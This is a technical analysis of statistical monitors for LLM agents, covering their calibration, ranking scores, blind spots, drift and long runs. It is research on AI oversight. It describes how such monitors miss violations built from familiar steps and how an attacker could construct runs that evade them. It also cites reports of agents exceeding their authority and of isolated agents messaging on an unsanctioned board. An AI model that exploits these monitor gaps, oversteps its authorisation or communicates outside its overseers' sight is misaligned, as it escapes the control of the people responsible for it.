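Wang and colleagues describe ProbGuard's explanations as "well-calibrated", but they did not compare predicted risks with how often violations occurred. A predictor is *calibrated* if, for example, 30% of the runs to which it gives a 30% risk end in a violation. The evidence they give is that the predicted collision risk for a slow car rises from 47% to 57% when a vehicle with priority is ahead. The change is in the right direction, but it doesn't show that either number is correct.

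The false alarms partly test whether the chain's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the monitor, with a threshold of 0.5, raises an alarm on 75 of 100 safe drives. At each alarm, the chain puts the chance of staying safe below 50%. If that is accurate, more than half of all drives with an alarm must end in a violation, so there must be more than 75 violations for every 100 safe drives. The probabilities can therefore be accurate only where at least 43% of drives (75 of 175) break a rule. That may be true of the violation scenarios in the test, which come from a tool for generating traffic violations, but it can't be true of ordinary traffic.

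The household results also allow a rough check of the chain's predicted probabilities. With a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard halts a run only if it predicts a violation with a probability above 70%. Compared with no monitor, this setting lowered the share of unsafe runs by 11.5 percentage points and the share of completed runs by 10.4, so only about 52% of the halted runs would have been unsafe. The chain's predictions therefore seem too high, though chance could explain the gap, since each rate has a margin of error of six or seven points. That margin assumes about 192 runs per setting, an estimate based on the halting percentages, which are all close to multiples of 1/192.

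### SafetyDrift's chain

*SafetyDrift* collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. It used 285 of them, which contained 2,375 transitions, to estimate a chain over its five risk levels.

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 81% | 12% | 7% |
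| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93% | 7% |

The 95% intervals extend at most four or five percentage points to either side of the estimates. For example, the interval for the move from "mild" to "violated" is 11% to 16%.

In this chain, an agent in any state will eventually violate a safety rule with probability 1. *SafetyDrift* attributes this to its scales for data exposure and tool use, which can only go up, but the more important cause is that the chain has no state for a finished task. In the logs, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation. If a run at "critical" also had a 12% chance of finishing at each step, roughly consistent with the average run length of 8.3 steps, its chance of ever reaching "violated" would be 7/19, or 37%. The paper acknowledges that real agents finish and stop, and its monitor predicts violations only within a fixed number of steps.

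### SafetyDrift's monitor

The monitor uses a separate chain for each of four task categories. Before each action, it works out the new risk level, looks up the chance of a violation within the next few steps and intervenes if it is too high. *SafetyDrift* tested the monitor on the remaining 72 runs, of which 38 contained a violation. For comparison, it tested a keyword rule, which flags network tools and any code execution on sensitive data, and a judge based on Claude Haiku.

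| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Keyword rule | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Haiku, judging one action at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Haiku, with the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |

SafetyDrift's warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. Because there were so few test runs, the 95% intervals are wide, at 83% to 99% for the detection rate and 5% to 27% for the false-alarm rate. Each check takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond, compared with about 600 milliseconds for the judge, but SafetyDrift's figure cannot include the 15% of steps that it labels by calling Haiku.

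The task category alone could explain the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates. Violations occurred in all 100 research and communication runs, 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, 4 of the 90 system administration runs and 2 of the 67 debugging runs. *SafetyDrift* kept these proportions when it split the data, so the 72 test runs should include about 20 research and communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with violations. A rule that flags every run in these two categories and no others would therefore detect 36 of the 38 runs with violations and raise 4 false alarms in the 34 safe runs. Its detection rate of 94.7% and false-alarm rate of 11.8% would be the same as the monitor's.

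Judging by its predicted probabilities, the monitor seems to behave much like this rule. In data-handling tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps is between 56% and 67% from every risk level short of "violated". In system administration and debugging, it is always below 5%. Any threshold between these figures flags every data-handling run and no run in the other two, whatever the agent does. This would also explain why the second-order monitor in the previous section got an identical score. The test shows that some kinds of task are much riskier than others, but it does not show that the chain can distinguish a safe data-handling run from an unsafe one.

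A developer who only wants to prevent violations may not need a chain. The monitor already calculates the risk level each proposed action would lead to, so it could block any action that would lead to "violated". The same rules define the violation labels, so this would prevent every labelled violation without false alarms. The keyword rule probably scored so low because many of its flags came only at the step of the violation, which *SafetyDrift* counts as too late. Early warning is still valuable if the agent needs time to change its plan, for example to remove personal details from a report before it writes the email.

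*SafetyDrift* also ran 19 tasks with Claude Haiku as the agent. The chance of moving from "mild" to "violated" was 11.6%, compared with 11.9% for Sonnet on the same scenarios. This suggests that the tasks matter more than the model, but the sample is too small to establish it.

### ProbGuard's method against a trained classifier

Researchers often use the AUROC to compare predictors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful run, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two successful runs score 0.6 and 0.2, the failed run scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

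By this measure, ProbGuard's household monitor scores about 0.63. The score is calculated here from the four halting settings in the table above, with straight lines drawn between their points.

Cho and colleagues reimplemented ProbGuard's method and applied it to logs from coding and customer-service agents to predict which runs would fail. They compared it with a classifier they trained on features of each run, such as how often the agent visited each state, how long its messages were and how many errors occurred there.

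| Dataset | ProbGuard's method | Features with a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, telecom support | 0.709 | 0.941 |
| tau2-bench, airline support | 0.723 | 0.864 |
| tau2-bench, retail support | 0.566 | 0.779 |
| SWE-agent, coding | 0.683 | 0.799 |
| SWE-smith, coding | 0.525 | 0.703 |

The classifier scored higher than ProbGuard on all five datasets, by an average of 0.176. ProbGuard was at a significant disadvantage because it normally relies on hand-written predicates about a specific danger, and nobody had written any for these logs. Cho and colleagues therefore used the agent's latest activity as the state and treated the activities most typical of failed runs as "unsafe". They also used ProbGuard to predict failed tasks, although its designers built it to predict broken safety rules.

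In other respects, they favoured it. For each dataset, they tried four numbers of unsafe activities with each of five prediction horizons and reported the best of the 20 results. They also reversed the ranking whenever that improved the score.

Cho and colleagues attribute part of the gap to ProbGuard's states, which they argue had too few visits for reliable estimates. This can't be the main reason, because both methods defined the state by the latest activity. The classifier had much more information, including message lengths and errors, which were not in the chain, and it learned directly from past outcomes how to weigh that information.

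On SWE-agent, run length alone gave an AUROC of 0.659, almost as good as ProbGuard's 0.683. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues compared their features with a simpler predictor. They fitted one Markov chain to successful runs and one to failed runs, then scored each new run by which chain made it more likely. The chains scored well below the features on SWE-agent (0.626 against 0.813) but nearly matched them on SWE-smith (0.711 against 0.718).

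A few states can predict failure well if they reflect risk. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to predict failures from the steps so far, then built an automaton that merges histories only if similar shares of them led to failure. Depending on the benchmark, these automata had 5 to 32 states on average, and kept 91% of the network's score on a ranking measure similar to AUROC.

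### Hard tasks and failing runs

Predicting that a task is hard differs from detecting that a particular run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using logs in which the same agent attempts each task several times. In its example, an agent solves one coding task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but an AUROC of 0.5 within either task, because all ten attempts get the same score.

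On the logs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.9% of the pairs of runs compared in the usual AUROC came from different tasks or different agents. A predictor that used only an agent's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC of 0.945 on one large set of SWE-agent runs.

They also rebuilt the classifier of Cho and colleagues and got an AUROC of 0.806 for complete SWE-agent runs, close to the published 0.799. Its AUROC after one turn was 0.565 across tasks and only 0.507 within tasks. Their own predictors improved within tasks from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after twenty.

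Some published results for unfinished runs are too optimistic because they depend on the run's final length, which a live monitor can't know. For example, Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.656 on SWE-agent after the first 25% of each run. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replaced the 25% mark with a fixed number of turns that showed the classifier about as much of the run, its score fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

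A monitor needs a much higher score for early stopping to help. In simulations with recorded coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only if the monitor's AUROC within tasks was at least 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the token budget. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. These thresholds apply when the aim is to avoid wasting tokens. A weaker monitor could still be useful if it prevents an expensive mistake, such as a payment to a fraudster.

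The base rate also matters when someone turns a ranking into an alarm. Cho and colleagues built a simple monitor for SWE-agent from two rules, one of which detects runs that keep returning to the same states. When the monitor flags a run, the run fails 85.9% of the time, but 84.3% of all runs in these logs fail, so the alarm adds very little information. The monitor scored 0.904 on F1, which combines the accuracy of the alarms with the share of failures detected. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914.

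### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a monitor's risks of 80%, 40% and 20% became 8%, 4% and 2%, the AUROC would stay the same. The comparison between ProbGuard's method and the classifier therefore shows which one ranks runs better, but not whether a predicted risk of 40% is correct. SafetyDrift's detection rate and ProbGuard's advantage over random halting don't show this either, since both depend only on which runs the monitor selects.

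The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of predicted probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. On one dataset with 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failures from the results of other attempts at the same task. Adding information from the current run improved the ranking of runs, raising the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.923, but the Brier score stayed at 0.103.

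Neither ProbGuard nor SafetyDrift reports a Brier score or compares predicted with observed risks on new runs. The only evidence of how accurate their probabilities are comes from rough checks like those above and from SafetyDrift's test of the Markov property, which its chain failed.

For many alarms, it is enough that the monitor ranks runs well by risk. Huang and colleagues ran the monitor on successful runs and set the threshold so that about 10% of them would trigger an alarm. With this method, the neural network detected between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. A shop could set the threshold for its refund monitor in the same way, even if every predicted risk were twice as high as it should be. But it would need accurate probabilities to decide whether a 3% risk of an unauthorised payment justifies the cost of a human check.

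## Where open-ended behaviour defeats the model

A monitor bases its predictions about a new run entirely on old runs. If the shop set its alarm threshold using last month's refunds, the alarm is useful only if this month's runs contain the same kinds of events in similar proportions. Language-model agents break this condition more easily than ordinary software because they may respond to a customer in ways nobody listed in advance.

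### Events that no predicate describes

Suppose a customer talks the refund agent into paying €400 for a €40 kettle. The customer has passed the identity check and the payment call works, so the run goes through states U, V and *Done*, as most successful runs do. No predicate checks the amount, so the overpayment counts as a success in the chain and slightly raises the estimated success rate.

An analyst who thinks of overpayments can add a predicate for them, but nobody can write predicates for everything an agent might do, especially if it has general-purpose tools. In logs from the coding agent SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues found 175 different commands, which they grouped into seven categories such as "search", "edit" and "execute". A command that runs a test and one that uploads a password file could both count as "execute".

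Violations often look like progress. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 600 runs in which agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Qwen models overstepped their authority. Three language models judged the first violation in each run and classified 85.4% of these violations as steps that advanced the task, with no sign that the agent had made an error. A chain with states for progress and for errors would label most of them as progress. The exact percentage is unreliable, because the judges agreed barely more often than chance on the related question of why the agent had failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a more extreme case, in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. A developer who trusted the isolation would have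 had no reason to write a predicate for this event.

The best defence is an alarm for runs to which the model assigns a low probability. TriCEGAR, by Koohestani and colleagues, scores each run by the logarithm of the product of its transition probabilities. It raises an alarm if the score is far below the average of past runs, for example by more than 1.64 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would flag 5% of normal runs. Long runs have lower scores than short ones, since each transition multiplies the product by at most one. TriCEGAR therefore scores a live run's first ten transitions, for example, against the first ten of all earlier runs that lasted at least that long.

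In the refund chain, this rule flags any complete run with a probability below about 1%. If an honest customer's first two identity checks time out, the run is U, E, E, V, *Done*. The rule flags this run because its probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.7%. It does not flag the €400 refund, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

TriCEGAR's score also ignores how unusual a tool call is. Its model is an MDP, and the score uses the probability of each call's result. Suppose the agent has deleted a customer's record once before, and the call worked. The model then assigns that result a probability of 1, so a second deletion from the same state doesn't lower the score. Multiplying each result's probability by the share of visits to the state in which the agent chose that tool would fix this.

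A simpler alarm reports any transition that never occurred in the logs, but with too few logged runs, many alarms will concern normal behaviour that had not come up yet. Cho and colleagues calculate that about 693 traces are enough to observe all 51 transitions of the SWE-agent automaton with 95% confidence, if each transition occurs in at least 1% of runs. If the rarest occurred in only one run in 1,000, the same formula would require about 6,900 traces.

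Neither alarm detects a failure made of familiar steps. In the coding dataset SWE-smith, failed runs visited the loop between editing a file and reading the tool's output 8.4 times on average, compared with 5.1 for successful runs. Every transition in that loop is common. Cho and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could construct a run that replays perfectly by keeping to familiar pairs of activities.

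Both alarms also miss anything that the log doesn't record or the states don't distinguish. The shop therefore needs someone to read complete runs, including those that ended well. Reading 60 random runs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of anything that happens in 5% of runs, which is enough to discover a common missing predicate but not a rare one.

### A new model, prompt or tool

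When a shop replaces the language model behind its agent, the tools stay the same and the new logs look much like the old ones. On tau2-bench, for instance, one automaton replayed all four models' traces perfectly. Cho and colleagues also trained a failure predictor on each model's runs and tested it on the runs of all four.

| Tasks | AUROC, same model | AUROC, other models | Worst pair of models |
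|---|---|---|---|
| Airline support | 0.926 | 0.773 | 0.56 |
| Retail support | 0.749 | 0.681 | 0.54 |
| Telecom support | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.82 |
| Mean | 0.877 | 0.786 | |

The graph of states and transitions thus transferred between models better than the signs of failure did. For airline and retail support, transfer was worst from o4-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the predictor did little better than guessing. Cho and colleagues attribute the gap to failure modes that are partly specific to each model. All four models are from 2025 or earlier and used the same tools, so the results don't show how well a predictor would transfer to a much newer model.

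A Markov chain's results depend on its transition probabilities as well as its graph. Suppose the shop's new model gives up more often after an error. The probability of moving from E to V falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the probability of failing from E rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Every new run still replays perfectly on the old graph, but the success rate falls from 69% to 63%.

The pass rate is slow to reveal this. After 100 runs its margin of error is more than 9 points, so a result of 63% is compatible with the old 69%. By then the agent has visited E about 35 times and moved on to V after about 30% of those visits, with a margin of about 15 points, which excludes the old 50%. Comparing the new counts with the old ones row by row can therefore detect a change sooner. But with 20 rows and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about one row will seem to have changed when nothing has.

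A new tool with a new name is easier to detect than an existing tool whose behaviour has changed. When Cho and colleagues replayed traces from one dataset on another dataset's automaton, at most 51% of the steps matched. But if the payment service starts to return "success" for payments that are still pending, the log shows more successful refunds and no new transitions. A reworded prompt may show up in the log only through what the agent does next.

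The best precaution is to record the version of the model, the prompt and every tool with each run, and to start new counts whenever any of these changes. The old counts can still help as a starting point. For example, the analyst could scale the old row for E down to 20 imaginary visits, 10 of which led to V. If the new agent moves to V in 11 of 35 visits, the combined estimate is 21/55, or 38%, which is closer to the new rate (31%) than to the old one (50%).

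### Easy and hard tasks in one chain

Even if the agent and its tools stay the same, one chain may fail to describe all of the agent's tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 500 easy and 500 hard tasks, and the chain has a single working state. At each step of an easy task, the agent succeeds with probability 45%, fails with probability 5% and otherwise carries on. For a hard task, these probabilities are 2%, 8% and 90%. The agent eventually completes 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, for a total of 550 successes in 1,000 runs.

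The easy tasks take 1,000 steps in total and the hard ones 5,000. At each step, the pooled chain therefore has a 9.2% chance of success (550/6,000), a 7.5% chance of failure and an 83.3% chance of continuing. It gives the correct overall success rate of 55%, as it must for complete logs, but it describes long runs badly.

| Steps taken so far | Runs still going, pooled chain | Runs still going, logs | Chance of success from here, pooled chain | Chance of success from here, logs |
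|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 694 | 530 | 55% | 37% |
| 5 | 402 | 311 | 55% | 24% |
| 10 | 162 | 175 | 55% | 20% |
| 20 | 26 | 61 | 55% | 20% |

Most easy tasks end within a few steps, so nearly all longer runs are on hard tasks. This makes the agent look in the logs as if it gets worse the longer it works, although its chances at each step never change within a task. A chain with one working state gives the same chance of success after any number of steps, so no choice of probabilities could reproduce the last column.

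The pooled chain overestimates the benefit of a higher step limit. It predicts that raising the limit from 10 to 20 would add 7.4 percentage points to the success rate, but the true gain is 2.3 points.

Real logs show the same pattern. In Cho and colleagues' data, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 29 steps for SWE-agent and 18 for SWE-smith. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this difference, but so would an agent that gets lost partway through a task. To separate the two explanations, one can run the agent many times on the same task and check whether its chance of success per step still falls as the runs get longer.

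TraceToChain's success-time test would easily reject the pooled chain in the example, because 77% of all successes in the logs occur by the third step, compared with 42% in the chain. The comparison with a second-order chain would hardly help, because the state before "working" is nearly always "working" as well. For the refund chain, only the second-order comparison detected the memory of errors, so it is worth running both tests. If either test fails, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends dividing the traces into more uniform groups before pooling any counts.

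The analyst can also reweight separate chains for easy and hard tasks. If the share of hard tasks rises from 50% to 70%, the expected success rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20%, or 41%, while the pooled chain would still predict 55%. Reweighting only works if someone can tell easy tasks from hard ones before the run starts. Otherwise, a predicate such as "more than five steps so far" would at least let the chain predict the true 24% success rate for long runs, though the chain would need new counts whenever the mix of tasks changed.

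### Agents that receive warnings

A monitor can make its own chain out of date. Wang and colleagues collected ProbGuard's traces before deployment, from agents that received no warnings. When the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt, the agent may behave differently, as intended, but the chain still describes how it behaves without warnings.

In ProbGuard's household test, warnings cut the share of unsafe runs from 41% to 14%, so a chain that matched the original runs would overestimate the warned agent's risk almost threefold. Of the warned runs, 38% were neither unsafe nor completed, which never happened without a monitor. If the chain's training runs were also all either unsafe or completed, it had no data on runs like these.

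ProbGuard does not re-estimate its chain while it runs, and Wang and colleagues list online updates as future work. AgentGuard does, but Koohestani reports no measurements of how well this works.

Updating can correct the probabilities of familiar transitions, but it adapts slowly if it keeps all the old data. Suppose the agent's chance of moving from E to V falls from 50% to 30% after 260 logged visits to E. The running average then takes another 260 visits to fall to 40%. An average of only the latest 100 visits would adapt faster, but would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

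Updating can also make a monitor switch itself off. Suppose the shop's monitor warns the refund agent in state E whenever the predicted chance of a refund is below 60%. Of 200 earlier runs that reached E without a warning, half ended in a refund, so the monitor starts to warn. The warnings raise the refund rate to 70%. After 200 warned runs, the combined estimate is (100 + 140)/400, or 60%, and the warnings stop. The refund rate then returns to 50% until the estimate drops below the threshold and the warnings resume. The estimate therefore hovers around 60%, although the actual rate is 70% with warnings and 50% without them.

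To prevent this, the analyst can include "has received a warning" in the state, so that warned and unwarned runs have separate rows. In an MDP such as AgentGuard's, the warning could instead be an action with its own probabilities. But if the monitor warns every time the agent reaches E, the row for unwarned runs receives no new data, and the shop can no longer tell whether a newer version of the agent still needs the warnings. To find out, it would have to withhold them in a small random share of runs, which is acceptable when the risk is a slow refund but not when it is an unattended stove.

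Halting causes a worse version of this problem. A monitor like ProbGuard uses only the current abstract state to decide whether to halt a run. If it halts every run that reaches state E, later logs contain no steps out of E and can't be used to correct an estimate that is too pessimistic.

Updating cannot add a missing predicate or separate tasks that the states merge. The learner would count the €400 refund as a success every time. Updating also does not help with the first occurrence of a rare disaster, because the learner can count it only after it happens.

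### Runs of many hours

Most of the published chains describe older or smaller models on short tasks. ProbGuard's household agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, and SafetyDrift's runs averaged 8.3 steps. The SWE-agent runs, the longest that Cho and colleagues describe, averaged 87 steps, but the attack in METR's report lasted several days. An agent that makes one tool call every 30 seconds makes 960 calls in eight hours. None of the analyses described so far fits a chain to an agent that works for this long.

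Small errors in the estimated probabilities matter much more in long runs. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each call, it completes 99.2% of tasks with 8 calls and 38% of tasks with 960 calls. If the true chance is 0.2%, these figures fall to 98.4% and 15%.

Alarms for new transitions also become less useful as runs get longer. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being a harmless new transition, the chance of a false alarm is 1% in a run of 10 steps and 63% in a run of 1,000.

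Longer tasks are usually more varied too, which requires more states. Cho and colleagues expect that for agents with many more possible actions, their automata would no longer be compact and each state would have fewer observations. The team would also have fewer runs to learn from, since 700 eight-hour runs take 5,600 hours of agent time.

An agent's own history may have more influence in a long run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested this with a simple task in which models repeatedly look up numbers and add them to a running total. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), accuracy per step fell over time, and earlier errors in the context caused further errors, whatever the model's size. This is stronger evidence than the patterns in ordinary agent logs, where hard tasks could explain why errors cluster. But the effect disappeared when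 the models reasoned before answering. Chains fitted to older agents may therefore include a dependence on past errors that newer reasoning models don't have, at least in simple tasks.

Evidence of slower changes over hundreds of interactions is weak. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that agents' behaviour changed detectably after a median of 73 interactions, and that the decline sped up later. These figures come from a simulation, so they follow from its assumptions and don't measure the behaviour of real agents.

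Changing the agent can make a chain fit better. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* limited the context of Gemma 3 12B to its most recent turns, so it saw fewer of its own past errors. The model performed better as its context got shorter. Asking models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect of past errors. Limiting the context also helps the analyst, because the agent's next action can then depend only on the recent turns and anything else still in its prompt.

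However, this worked because the running total was the only information the task needed from earlier turns. A refund agent given only its last three turns may lose the fact that the customer has passed the identity check. Its software would have to keep such facts in a short record and include them in the prompt at every step. The record's fields would be natural predicates for the chain, since they would hold most of the information the agent still has about earlier turns.

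For tasks that need more memory, an analyst could divide each run into phases, such as finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix, and fit a small chain to each. In a related approach, Cho and colleagues used an algorithm to group activities into broader states, partly by how often runs that contain them succeed. This raised the AUROC for predicting failure by 0.044 on average over eight datasets. Even with small chains, the analyst would still have to test whether what happens in one phase affects the next, because a poor fix may cause no error in its own phase but lead to a failure hours later.
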